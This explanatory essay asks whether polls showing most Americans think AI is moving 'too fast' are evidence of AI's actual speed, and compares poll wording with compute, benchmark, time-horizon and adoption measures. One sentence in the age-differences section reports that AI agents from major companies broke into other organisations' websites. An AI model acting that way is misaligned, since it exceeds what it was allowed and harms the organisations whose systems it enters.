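# Is the public's sense that AI is moving too fast evidence of how fast AI is moving?

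## What does someone who says AI is moving too fast claim?

Pollsters often ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, and most people in the United States answer "too fast". That answer sounds like a description of the technology as well as an opinion about it, so someone who forecasts AI progress might wonder whether the public has noticed something about its speed. Whether it has depends a good deal on what people mean by "too fast".

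In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about the pace of AI development. According to its report *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI technology in the U.S. was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. The 64% figure could come from a public that has watched AI speed up, or from one that sees AI moving just as it did before and has lost patience with it.

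### Perceived pace and acceptable pace

Someone who says that AI is developing too fast is comparing how fast she thinks it is developing (her perceived pace) with the fastest development she would be content with (her acceptable pace). Similarly, someone who calls a bath too hot is comparing the water with the temperature she likes, and another person may find the same water comfortable.

People can differ both in how fast they think AI is moving and in how fast they are comfortable with it moving. The Associated Press spoke to Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, for a story that ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. She thinks that AI, once it gets going, "progresses fast on its own", but says "the speed doesn't really bother me". If she rated AI's pace at 8 out of ten and was comfortable with 9, she would not call it too fast.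 A neighbour who rated it at only 4 but was comfortable with 3 would, even though he thinks AI is moving much more slowly than she does.

A little algebra shows what this does to a percentage. Give each person a gap, perceived pace minus acceptable pace, so that everyone with a gap above zero says "too fast". Suppose that the gaps follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) across the population. Its average is P − A, where P is the average perceived pace and A the average acceptable pace, and its standard deviation σ measures how widely people's gaps spread around that average. Then

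share saying "too fast" = Φ((P − A)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If P equals A, the share is Φ(0), or 50%. To reach 64% the average gap has to grow to about 0.36σ, because Φ(0.36) is about 0.64.

Suppose σ is 2.5 points on the ten-point scale, so that a shift of 0.36σ is 0.9 points, and P and A both start at 6. If AI comes to seem faster and P rises to 6.9 while A stays at 6, the share rises from 50% to 64%. The share rises by the same amount if AI seems no faster but tolerance drops, so that A falls to 5.1. It does so even if AI comes to seem slower and P falls to 5.5, as long as A falls to 4.6. Someone who sees only the two percentages can't tell which of these changes happened.

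A change in the spread can also change the share. If people came to agree more closely and σ halved, a share of 64% would rise to about 76% with both averages unchanged.

The bell curve also means that the share saying "too fast" rises less with each equal shift in opinion as it nears 100%. If the average gap grows by 0.36σ at a time, the share goes from 50% to 64%, then to roughly 76%, 86%, 93%, 96% and 98%. Each step is the same change in how people feel about AI's speed, but the first adds 14 points and the last adds 2. Only people near the boundary switch their answer, so a person who already thought AI was moving far too fast gives the same answer after its speed doubles. Once almost everyone is on the "too fast" side, few people are left near the boundary to switch.

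When almost everyone already says AI is moving too fast, small differences between survey questions can outweigh a real change in opinion. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast in early May 2026, and about two-thirds said so in response to a similar question three weeks later. Some of that difference may be chance or a real change of opinion, but it is larger than the entire effect of a 0.36σ shift in a public that starts at 95%.

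### The same problem with government spending

Political scientists have worked for decades with survey questions of this form, such as whether the United States spends too much, too little or about the right amount on defence or welfare. *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien 1995) models the answer as the level of spending the public prefers minus the level it gets, or thinks it gets. A change in the answer is then the change in the preferred level minus the change in policy. Wlezien assumed only that some people want more spending than others. He thought that supposing people have a specific dollar figure in mind "would border on the absurd". The ten-point scale above should be read the same way.

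Researchers can look up the budget but not the level of spending people prefer, so Wlezien had to find stand-ins for it. For defence he used how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. The lack of a direct measure matters because, as Hiaeshutter-Rice, Soroka and Wlezien point out in *Freedom of the Press and Public Responsiveness*, people's answers stay the same when policy and preference move together. Soroka (2017) gave an example in conference slides on work in progress with Wlezien. Measured as the share wanting more welfare spending minus the share wanting less, American support for it seemed not to have grown in 40 years. After factoring out actual spending, the two researchers estimated that the preferred level had risen. Flat AI polls could hide movement in the same way if AI seemed faster every year but the public got used to it at the same rate.

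The answer "about right" is also ambiguous. Wlezien noted that it covers people close to wanting less as well as people close to wanting more, and a post on an LSE blog raises the question of whether those who choose it are happy with things as they are. Some of them may have no view. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which reported "not sure" as a separate answer, 16% were unsure and 19% called the pace about right.

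### Faster than expected

Some pollsters ask about surprise instead. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from March of that year, asked whether AI development was moving faster than people had expected, not as fast, or about as fast. Of those polled, 51% said faster, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast.

This surprise question compares the pace people perceive with the pace they expected, and leaves out the pace they would accept. A worried engineer who predicted today's progress five years ago can truthfully say that AI is moving about as fast as she expected and also far too fast. An enthusiast can be astonished by AI's progress and want more of it. The question is attractive to forecasters because respondents don't have to say whether the speed is good or bad.

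Asking people whether AI is moving faster than they expected also has weaknesses. If AI kept up the same rapid pace for ten years, people would presumably come to expect it, and the share answering "faster" would fall even though AI had not slowed. Respondents also have to remember what they used to expect, and many may have had no expectations about AI before 2023.

Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to answer "too quickly" in the AP-NORC poll, but only 7 points more likely to tell Quinnipiac that AI had advanced faster than they expected. This hints that the parties differ more over how much speed they will accept than over how fast they think AI is moving. The evidence is weak, because these were separate polls six months apart and the parties may have started with different expectations.

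Other poll questions measure what pace people find acceptable without measuring how fast they think AI is moving. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% preferred that companies take their time with AI and avoid errors, even if that delays breakthroughs, while 23% wanted it quickly, even with mistakes. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. A respondent can pick "slowly" or "careful" while believing that AI is already slow. The answers also partly reflect how people feel about errors in the first poll and rivalry with China in the second, because the questions tie speed to those issues.

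### The pace of what?

So far "pace" has stood for one thing. Respondents may have several in mind, and these need not move together.

Someone who says AI is moving too fast may mean its capability (what AI systems can do when tested), its deployment (how much people, firms and governments use it), or its effects on jobs and daily life. These can change at different rates. A laboratory can build a much better system that hardly anyone uses for a year, and offices can adopt many AI tools while the underlying systems barely improve. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press for the story in the Los Angeles Times, pictures self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock. If he says "too fast", he may well mean how soon that will happen, and a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of that.

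Quinnipiac found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Yet people's sense of how much AI affects their own day-to-day lives hardly changed. Someone would therefore have had reason to call AI's pace quick if she judged it by what her friends were doing or by her fears for the job market, but not if she judged it by her own daily life.

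People may also mean that AI is moving too fast relative to regulation. "Too fast" is then partly a complaint about legislators, and many Americans seem to share it. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% said the government has done "too little" to regulate AI. In the formula, regulation affects A. A person who would accept fast development only under strict rules might stop saying "too fast" once a law passes, even if every AI company kept working at the same speed.

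Speed is easy to confuse with the level AI has already reached and with acceleration, which is a change in speed. A teacher who says "too fast" because she dislikes what chatbots do to homework may be objecting to where AI is now, however long it took to get there. A car at a steady 90 miles an hour is going too fast for most roads but is not accelerating. Similarly, if AI gained the same number of points on some test every year, and people's tolerance never changed, the same share would say "too fast" in every year's poll. Only a rising share would suggest acceleration, because a share that stayed high would fit a steady speed that was high relative to tolerance.

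Whether AI is accelerating depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the longest job an AI system can finish goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight, in successive years. Its pace is constant if measured in doublings, at one a year, but accelerating if measured in hours, since it gains one hour, then two, then four. A respondent who thinks in hours and an analyst who thinks in doublings could watch the same system and disagree about whether it was speeding up. Anyone making a claim about measured pace therefore has to specify which quantity is changing, such as the computing power used for training, test scores, or the share of firms using AI.

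### What a good poll guarantees

None of this is a criticism of how pollsters draw their samples. A representative sample resembles the whole population in the ways that matter for the question, and the surest way to get one is to give everyone a known chance of selection. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits this way.

Chance still makes one such sample differ from the next, and the margin of error describes by how much. For a simple random sample of 2,140 people who split evenly, it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/2,140), or about 2.1 percentage points. Real margins are usually wider, because pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to match the population, which makes the estimate less precise. AP-NORC (2026) reports a margin of 2.9 points at the 95% confidence level in its full results. If the center repeated the poll many times and drew a range extending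 one margin of error either side of each result, about 95% of those ranges would contain the figure it would get by asking every adult in the country. For the too-fast question, the range runs from about 61% to 67%.

The margin of sampling error doesn't cover every error in measuring opinion. Fox News warns its readers that the wording and order of questions can also influence results. Nor does the margin measure whether respondents are right. If AP-NORC interviewed every adult in America, the sampling error would vanish and the center would know exactly how many people think AI is developing too fast, but it would learn nothing more about how fast AI is developing unless people's answers depend on that speed.

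That dependence is what makes something evidence. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, a woman in a windowless office who wants to know whether it is raining might see a colleague come in with an umbrella. If he carries it on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, the ratio is 80/20, or 4, and she has decent evidence of rain. If he carries it every day, rainy or dry, the ratio is 100/100, or 1, and she learns nothing from seeing it.

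The ratio depends on both the observation and the claim, so the 64% has a different ratio for each claim. If the claim is that most American adults think AI is developing faster than they would like, a well-run poll that finds 64% saying so is very strong evidence. If the claim is that AI sped up over the past year, the ratio depends on how probable such a result would be in a year when AI accelerated and in a year when it did not. People who want AI to move much more slowly than they are ever likely to perceive it moving would say "too fast" in both years, like the man who always carries his umbrella, so their answers would not help show whether AI had accelerated.

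## What have polls found since 2023?

Since 2023, polls have found that anywhere from 49% to 71% of Americans say AI is moving too fast. The low figure comes from the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group. The high one comes from The Economist/YouGov (2026), a regular poll. Much of the 22-point difference comes from how pollsters asked, so it doesn't mean that public opinion shifted that much in three years.

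Some polls didn't ask people how fast they thought AI was moving. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% wanted to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. Fox News (2026) asked registered voters about the use of AI, and 59% said it was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

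| Pollster and dates | Who answered | Question (pollster's own words in quotation marks) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute (AIMS), 2023 | U.S. adults | Whether AI development is too fast | 49% too fast |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 Americans | Whether to slow down or speed up AI development | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News, 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI in the United States is moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace | 59% too quickly, 33% right pace, 6% too slowly |
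| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | U.S. adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 U.S. adults | "Is the pace of AI development moving faster than you expected", not as fast, or about as fast? | 51% faster, 38% about as fast, 8% not as fast, 4% no answer |
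| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 1,549 adult citizens | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | 71% too fast, 27% right pace, 2% too slowly |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 1,604 adult citizens | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly, 12% don't know |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 U.S. adults | Whether AI technology in the U.S. is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

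AP-NORC's summary says "a quarter" of adults chose "about right", while the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times says 27%. "A quarter" is probably a rounding of 27%, since the shares of 64%, 27% and 8% add up to 99%.

### Two YouGov polls, three weeks apart

In early May 2026, 71% of YouGov's respondents said AI was moving too fast. By the start of June, 65% said so, according to The Economist/YouGov (2026). The drop may not mean that Americans' views changed in those three weeks.

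Chance differences in which Americans each poll sampled would seldom produce a fall of 6 points, though they may have here. Each poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points. Because chance can push one poll up and the other down, the margin for the difference between them is wider, at √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. The fall is slightly outside that margin, but YouGov rounds its percentages, so the unrounded difference could be as small as 5 points.

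A change in the answer options explains the fall in "too fast" answers better than a change in opinion does. In early May, YouGov offered three answers: too fast, right pace and too slowly. Three weeks later it also offered "don't know", which 12% of respondents chose. Between the two polls, "too fast" fell 6 points, "right pace" fell 5 and "too slowly" fell 1, for a total of 12. We would see these numbers if nobody had changed their mind and 12% of people had picked one of the three answers in the first poll only because "don't know" wasn't offered.

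If we exclude the 12% who said "don't know", the share saying "too quickly" is 65/88, or 74%. That is 3 points higher than in early May, a difference that chance could easily produce. If we include them, the share fell by 6 points, so the direction of the change depends on how we treat people who have no view.

Leaving out people with no opinion assumes that they would have split the same way as everyone else. If opinion did not change, that assumption is wrong, because only half of the 12 points (6) came from "too fast", compared with 74% among people who had a view. People with no opinion may well choose the middle answer when they have to pick one.

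YouGov changed other things too. The later question mentioned "too quickly" and "too slowly", but "about the right pace" appeared only in the list of answers. It also came right after a question about whether AI thinks and reasons better or worse than humans. In early May, the question about pace was the first one about AI and followed one about affirmative action. Someone who has just said that AI reasons worse than people, as 43% did, might find its progress less alarming. To separate these effects, YouGov would have to give the two versions to random halves of one sample in the same week.

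The "don't know" option also changed how the political parties compared. Between the two polls, the share who said "too fast" fell by 2 points among Republicans, 6 among Democrats and 10 among independents. The larger drop among independents doesn't necessarily mean that more of them changed their minds, because many gave neither of the two main answers in the later poll. YouGov found that 59% of independents said "too quickly" and 19% said "about the right pace", leaving more than a fifth who said neither, compared with 9% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans. Among people who chose one of those two answers, 76% of independents said "too quickly", close to the 78% of Democrats and above the 70% of Republicans.

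The same arithmetic shows that Pew's 63% in February and AP-NORC's 64% in September are less alike than they look. In Pew's poll, 16% of respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers cover 99% of its sample. Among people who took a position, 75% of Pew's respondents said AI was moving too quickly (63/84), compared with 65% of AP-NORC's (64/99). The headline figures are close only because Pew's "not sure" option lowered its figure to about the level of AP-NORC's.

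Pollsters also have to decide how to record people who say they don't know when the question doesn't offer that answer. Pew Research Center (2026) says in the notes to a June survey that it records telephone respondents who say this as "no answer". When a question does offer "not sure", the "no answer" category covers only people who skipped the question online or refused to answer it by phone.

### Use, development and slowing down

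Fox asked about the use of AI, while most of the other pollsters asked about its development or advance. Someone who loves the AI tools they use at work could still fear what the laboratories will build next.

Many of Fox's respondents can't have been describing their own experience. In the same poll, 53% said AI had not made much difference in their lives. Since 59% said its use was moving too quickly, at least 12% of voters must have given both answers. They may have been thinking of other people's use of AI, or of its future use.

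Fox and AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States, while YouGov's questions didn't mention a country. The share of people who answered "too slow" was 6% for Fox and 8% for AP-NORC, but only 1% or 2% for YouGov and Pew. Perhaps some people who hear "in the United States" think of a race with China and answer that America should hurry. This is a guess, since the polls differ in several other ways.

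The AI Policy Institute's 72% is about what people want done. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose slowing it down, perhaps because she expects other countries to carry on. In mid-September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but that most also thought the U.S. had to develop it faster than China. Both views make sense together if China slows down too, or if a person hasn't had to choose between them.

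News reports often blur the difference between opinions about AI's speed and other opinions about AI. In *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, Pointer (2026) writes that 70% of people under 30 think the technology "should be slowed", although AP-NORC had asked whether it was developing too fast. RealClearPolling introduces Fox's result by saying that voters think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly, but Fox had asked about speed and confidence in the government in separate questions.

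Removing the middle answer also raises the figure. In Fox's December 2025 poll, which offered no middle answer, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach. Six weeks later, in January, 59% told Fox that AI's use was moving too quickly, and a third said the pace was right. If opinion was the same in both months, at least 21% of voters favoured care without thinking that AI was moving too fast. Most of them presumably said the pace was right in January but chose "careful" in December because they had to pick a side and the word is easy to agree with.

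### Samples and sponsors

The pollsters also found their respondents in different ways. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, Fox drew names at random from a national voter file, and AP-NORC and Pew use panels that they recruit by random sampling. YouGov (2026) selects respondents from an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys, so that together they resemble adult citizens.

With volunteers, the pollster has to assume that a 50-year-old woman who joined a survey panel thinks like other women her age. One reason to doubt this in polls about AI is that people who fill in online surveys for money are probably more at ease with computers than average, and may be more relaxed about AI.

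The sampling method doesn't explain much of the spread between polls. Among people who took a position, the share who said AI was moving too fast was 75% for Pew, 74% and 71% in YouGov's two polls, 65% for AP-NORC and 60% for Fox. Pew, AP-NORC and Fox all used random samples, yet they got both the highest figure and the two lowest.

Some polls have sponsors with a stake in the answer. In autumn 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). A sponsor can get a result it likes by choosing what to ask. This option combines speed with regulation, so someone who wanted strict rules and didn't care about speed would probably pick it. News organisations and universities also find majorities who think AI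 is moving too fast, so sponsors didn't create the majority, though it's reasonable to suspect them of adding several points to it.

### Which Americans say "too fast"?

Majorities of both parties say that AI is moving too fast. Democrats are more likely to say so, but the gap varies a lot between polls. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying so. The gap was 9 points in May (77% and 68%), according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), and 5 points in a YouGov poll three weeks later.

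The parties may have moved apart over the summer. By late September President Trump was openly resisting calls to slow AI down, and some Republicans may have followed him. But a CBS News poll, also conducted by YouGov, finished interviewing six days before AP-NORC began and reported that views on AI did not closely follow party. This suggests that some of the 22-point gap comes from how AP-NORC asked or whom it reached.

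Women were also more likely than men to tell Fox that the use of AI is moving too quickly. On Quinnipiac's surprise question, 56% of women and 45% of men said AI was moving faster than they had expected, a gap of 11 points, compared with 7 points between Democrats and Republicans. Education made little difference, with 53% of people with a four-year degree and 50% of those without one answering "faster".

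The polls conflict on whether younger or older adults are more likely to think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC found that 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 or over thought AI was developing too fast, according to Pointer. In YouGov's poll from early May, the figures were 64% of adults under 30 and 79% of those aged 65 or over. Fox had also found in January that people aged 65 or over were more likely than those under 30 to say "too quickly".

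The gaps between age groups only just exceed what chance might produce, because figures for an age group are much less certain than figures for the whole sample. If each of these age groups made up a fifth of its poll, its margin of error would be √5 times the overall margin, or about 6.5 points for AP-NORC and 7.8 for YouGov. The margin for the gap between two such groups would be √2 times wider again, at about 9 points for AP-NORC and 11 for YouGov. The actual gaps were 10 and 15 points.

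But the gaps run in opposite directions. The young were 15 points below the old in YouGov's poll and 10 points above them in AP-NORC's. That 25-point swing has a margin of error of √(9² + 11²), or about 14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

YouGov's opt-in panel doesn't explain it either, because Fox drew a random sample and found the same age pattern. Fox's question about "use" doesn't explain it, because YouGov asked about AI advancing and found the same pattern.

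The most obvious remaining explanation is timing. AP-NORC's interviews came after several months in which AI agents from major companies had broken into other organisations' websites, and young people may have turned against AI faster than older people. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* had already found that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 13 points among those under 30 and by 7 points overall between late 2023 and December 2025. In October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 65% of people under 30 said "bad", compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over.

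When Fox asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful and rapid development of AI, those under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 or over to favour a slower pace. A month later, the younger group was less likely than the older one to tell Fox that the use of AI was moving too quickly. Many young people probably use AI happily but distrust a race to build more of it, so their answers depend on whether the question is about use or development. That seems more likely than a change of mind within a month.

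Even that doesn't fit every poll. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in the Axios poll, 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to take their time, compared with 74% of Generation Z and only 63% of millennials, who are between the two in age. YouGov could test the timing explanation most simply by repeating its early May question word for word and breaking down the answers by age.

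Generations differ much less in how surprised they are. 54% of Generation Z, 49% of millennials, 50% of Generation X and 54% of baby boomers told Quinnipiac that AI was moving faster than they had expected. The figure was 42% among people born between 1928 and 1945, but 14% of them gave no answer. Among those who answered, it was 49%.

### Which comparisons over time are fair?

To find out whether opinion has changed, pollsters should ask the same question, with the same answer options, of the same kind of sample, and ideally at the same place in the questionnaire. No two polls in the table do this.

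The share of people who think AI is moving too fast may well have risen between 2023, when AIMS put it at 49%, and 2026, when AP-NORC put it at 64%. But we can't tell by how much from these two polls, because different organisations asked the question. Adding a single answer option was enough to account for a 6-point change at YouGov, and a new pollster usually changes much more about a survey than one answer option.

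The second match is between the 72% who wanted a slowdown in July 2023 and the 71% who said AI was moving too fast in May 2026. YouGov did the interviewing both times, but it asked what people wanted done in 2023 and how they felt about the pace in 2026. The similar figures therefore don't show that opinion was stable, and the share who thought AI was moving too fast could have risen or fallen a lot between those dates.

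Pollsters have repeated some other questions about AI, and changes in the answers to these are more meaningful. Fox found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. Each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, so a difference of more than about 4 points is unlikely to be chance, and the rise is probably real. The share confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026, which could easily be chance.

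Quinnipiac asked in April 2025 and again in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share saying "more harm" rose from 44% to 55%, while the share offering no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, "more harm" rose from 54% to 62%, an increase of 8 points instead of 11. People had become gloomier about AI, but some of the 11-point increase came from people who had no opinion in 2025 and had one a year later.

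## How fast has AI moved by the available measures?

To check whether poll answers follow the speed of AI, a forecaster has to measure that speed without asking the public. Four common measures are the computing power that goes into AI, test scores, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, and the number of people and firms using them. These measures have risen at very different rates. The length of software task that the best systems can complete has been growing about eightfold a year, while the share of U.S. firms using AI rose only from about 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026.

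### Computing power

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Anyone who knows the details of a training run can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the length of the run, and the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, running for 100 days at 40% of that speed, do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

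Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. It's hard to say whether this growth has continued, because the companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish their training compute. Outsiders who see this data can't share much of it either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026, including data on compute, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

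The computing capacity of the AI chips reaching the market each quarter has grown an estimated 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. These additions are doubling about every nine months, which is slower than in 2023, when they grew about sixfold. Total capacity, which includes chips from earlier years, was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in January 2026. The total can grow faster than the additions for a while after a boom like 2023's, because each quarter's new chips still add a lot of capacity relative to the existing stock.

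The supply of chips is only a rough guide to training compute. Companies also use chips to run experiments and answer customers' questions, so the supply could double without anyone training a larger model. Training compute is also a rough guide to capability, since better methods get more out of the same chips. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the recent speed-up it found in Anthropic's models.

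### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI models. It stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the mathematics for a similar index of maths tests. It supposes that

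chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and the chance rises towards 100% as its ability grows. Epoch looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. This lets it compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both.

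Ability has no natural unit, so Epoch AI has to choose a scale. It gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a score of 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, using data from 1 September 2026. If Epoch had given the same two models 0 and 100, the same progress would be about 70 points a year.

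The newest result is above that trend. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174, against a previous record of 169. The record a year earlier was 150, so the best score rose by 24 points in a year. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 when it came out on 18 November 2025, and the rise from that score is 21 points. A trend line is less sensitive to the choice of start date. Epoch's trend line gives about 168 for early November 2026, with a 90% prediction range that extends to about 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues point out that it is "just one data point".

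Scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the new leader with a score of 166, but by November Epoch listed it at 169. At 14 points a year, that 3-point revision equals more than two months of progress. A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee put Astra at 170 on maths benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, where an older Anthropic model scored 167.

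### METR's time horizon

METR tries to measure AI in working time, a unit people already understand. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times. The system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time.

To find it, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. One way to write the curve is

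chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the system completes 50% of two-hour tasks, about 35% of four-hour tasks and about 23% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours; the AI is usually several times faster. Its chance of success varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

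Estimates of how fast the horizon grows vary a good deal. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, but noted that growth may have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A more common reading is four months, the figure given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because doubling compounds, small differences in these estimates soon become large. In one year, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months, eightfold if every four months, and 17-fold if every 89 days. Over two years, the four-month and 89-day estimates imply 64-fold and nearly 300-fold growth.

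METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in the first half of 2026. To locate the 50% point, it needs tasks that a system fails about as often as it completes. If a system completes most of even the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50% beyond the data, and one or two extra failures can move that point a long way. The human times are also less reliable for long tasks, because in January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

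METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Growth on tasks that a computer can mark was still exponential, as Newsroom America reports, but AI did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

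A tenfold increase in task length may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so the time horizon probably exaggerates progress in those years compared with progress since.

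A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on them greatly overestimate what AI can do inside companies. He relies partly on data from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of research tasks that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed unaided. Between March and October 2026, that estimate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

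Fitting a METR-style curve to those figures, with each group of tasks placed at its middle length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. METR's tests had already put the leading model at 16 hours or more by May, so Naam seems right that the horizon is far shorter in real research. The growth rate differs less from METR's, with the horizon doubling about every five months, though this estimate is very rough because it uses only two points for each month. Naam also finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate, which matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

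### Use by people and firms

Measures of deployment mostly come from surveys. The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and the share that said yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. That is a rate of 6 percentage points a year.

The Census survey counts firms, so a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with thousands. It also records whether a firm uses AI, not how much, so the figure wouldn't change if every firm that already used AI doubled its use. A restaurant that asks a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September.

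*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024. Pew, which ran both surveys, changed the question between them. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and it asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up would count under the old wording but might not under the new one, so the true rise could be larger than 16 points. Pew's figures for ChatGPT alone are 18% in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, though the wording changed before the 2026 survey.

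### The measures side by side

| Measure | Latest change | Faster than before? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading closed models | No published figures for 2026 | Unknown |
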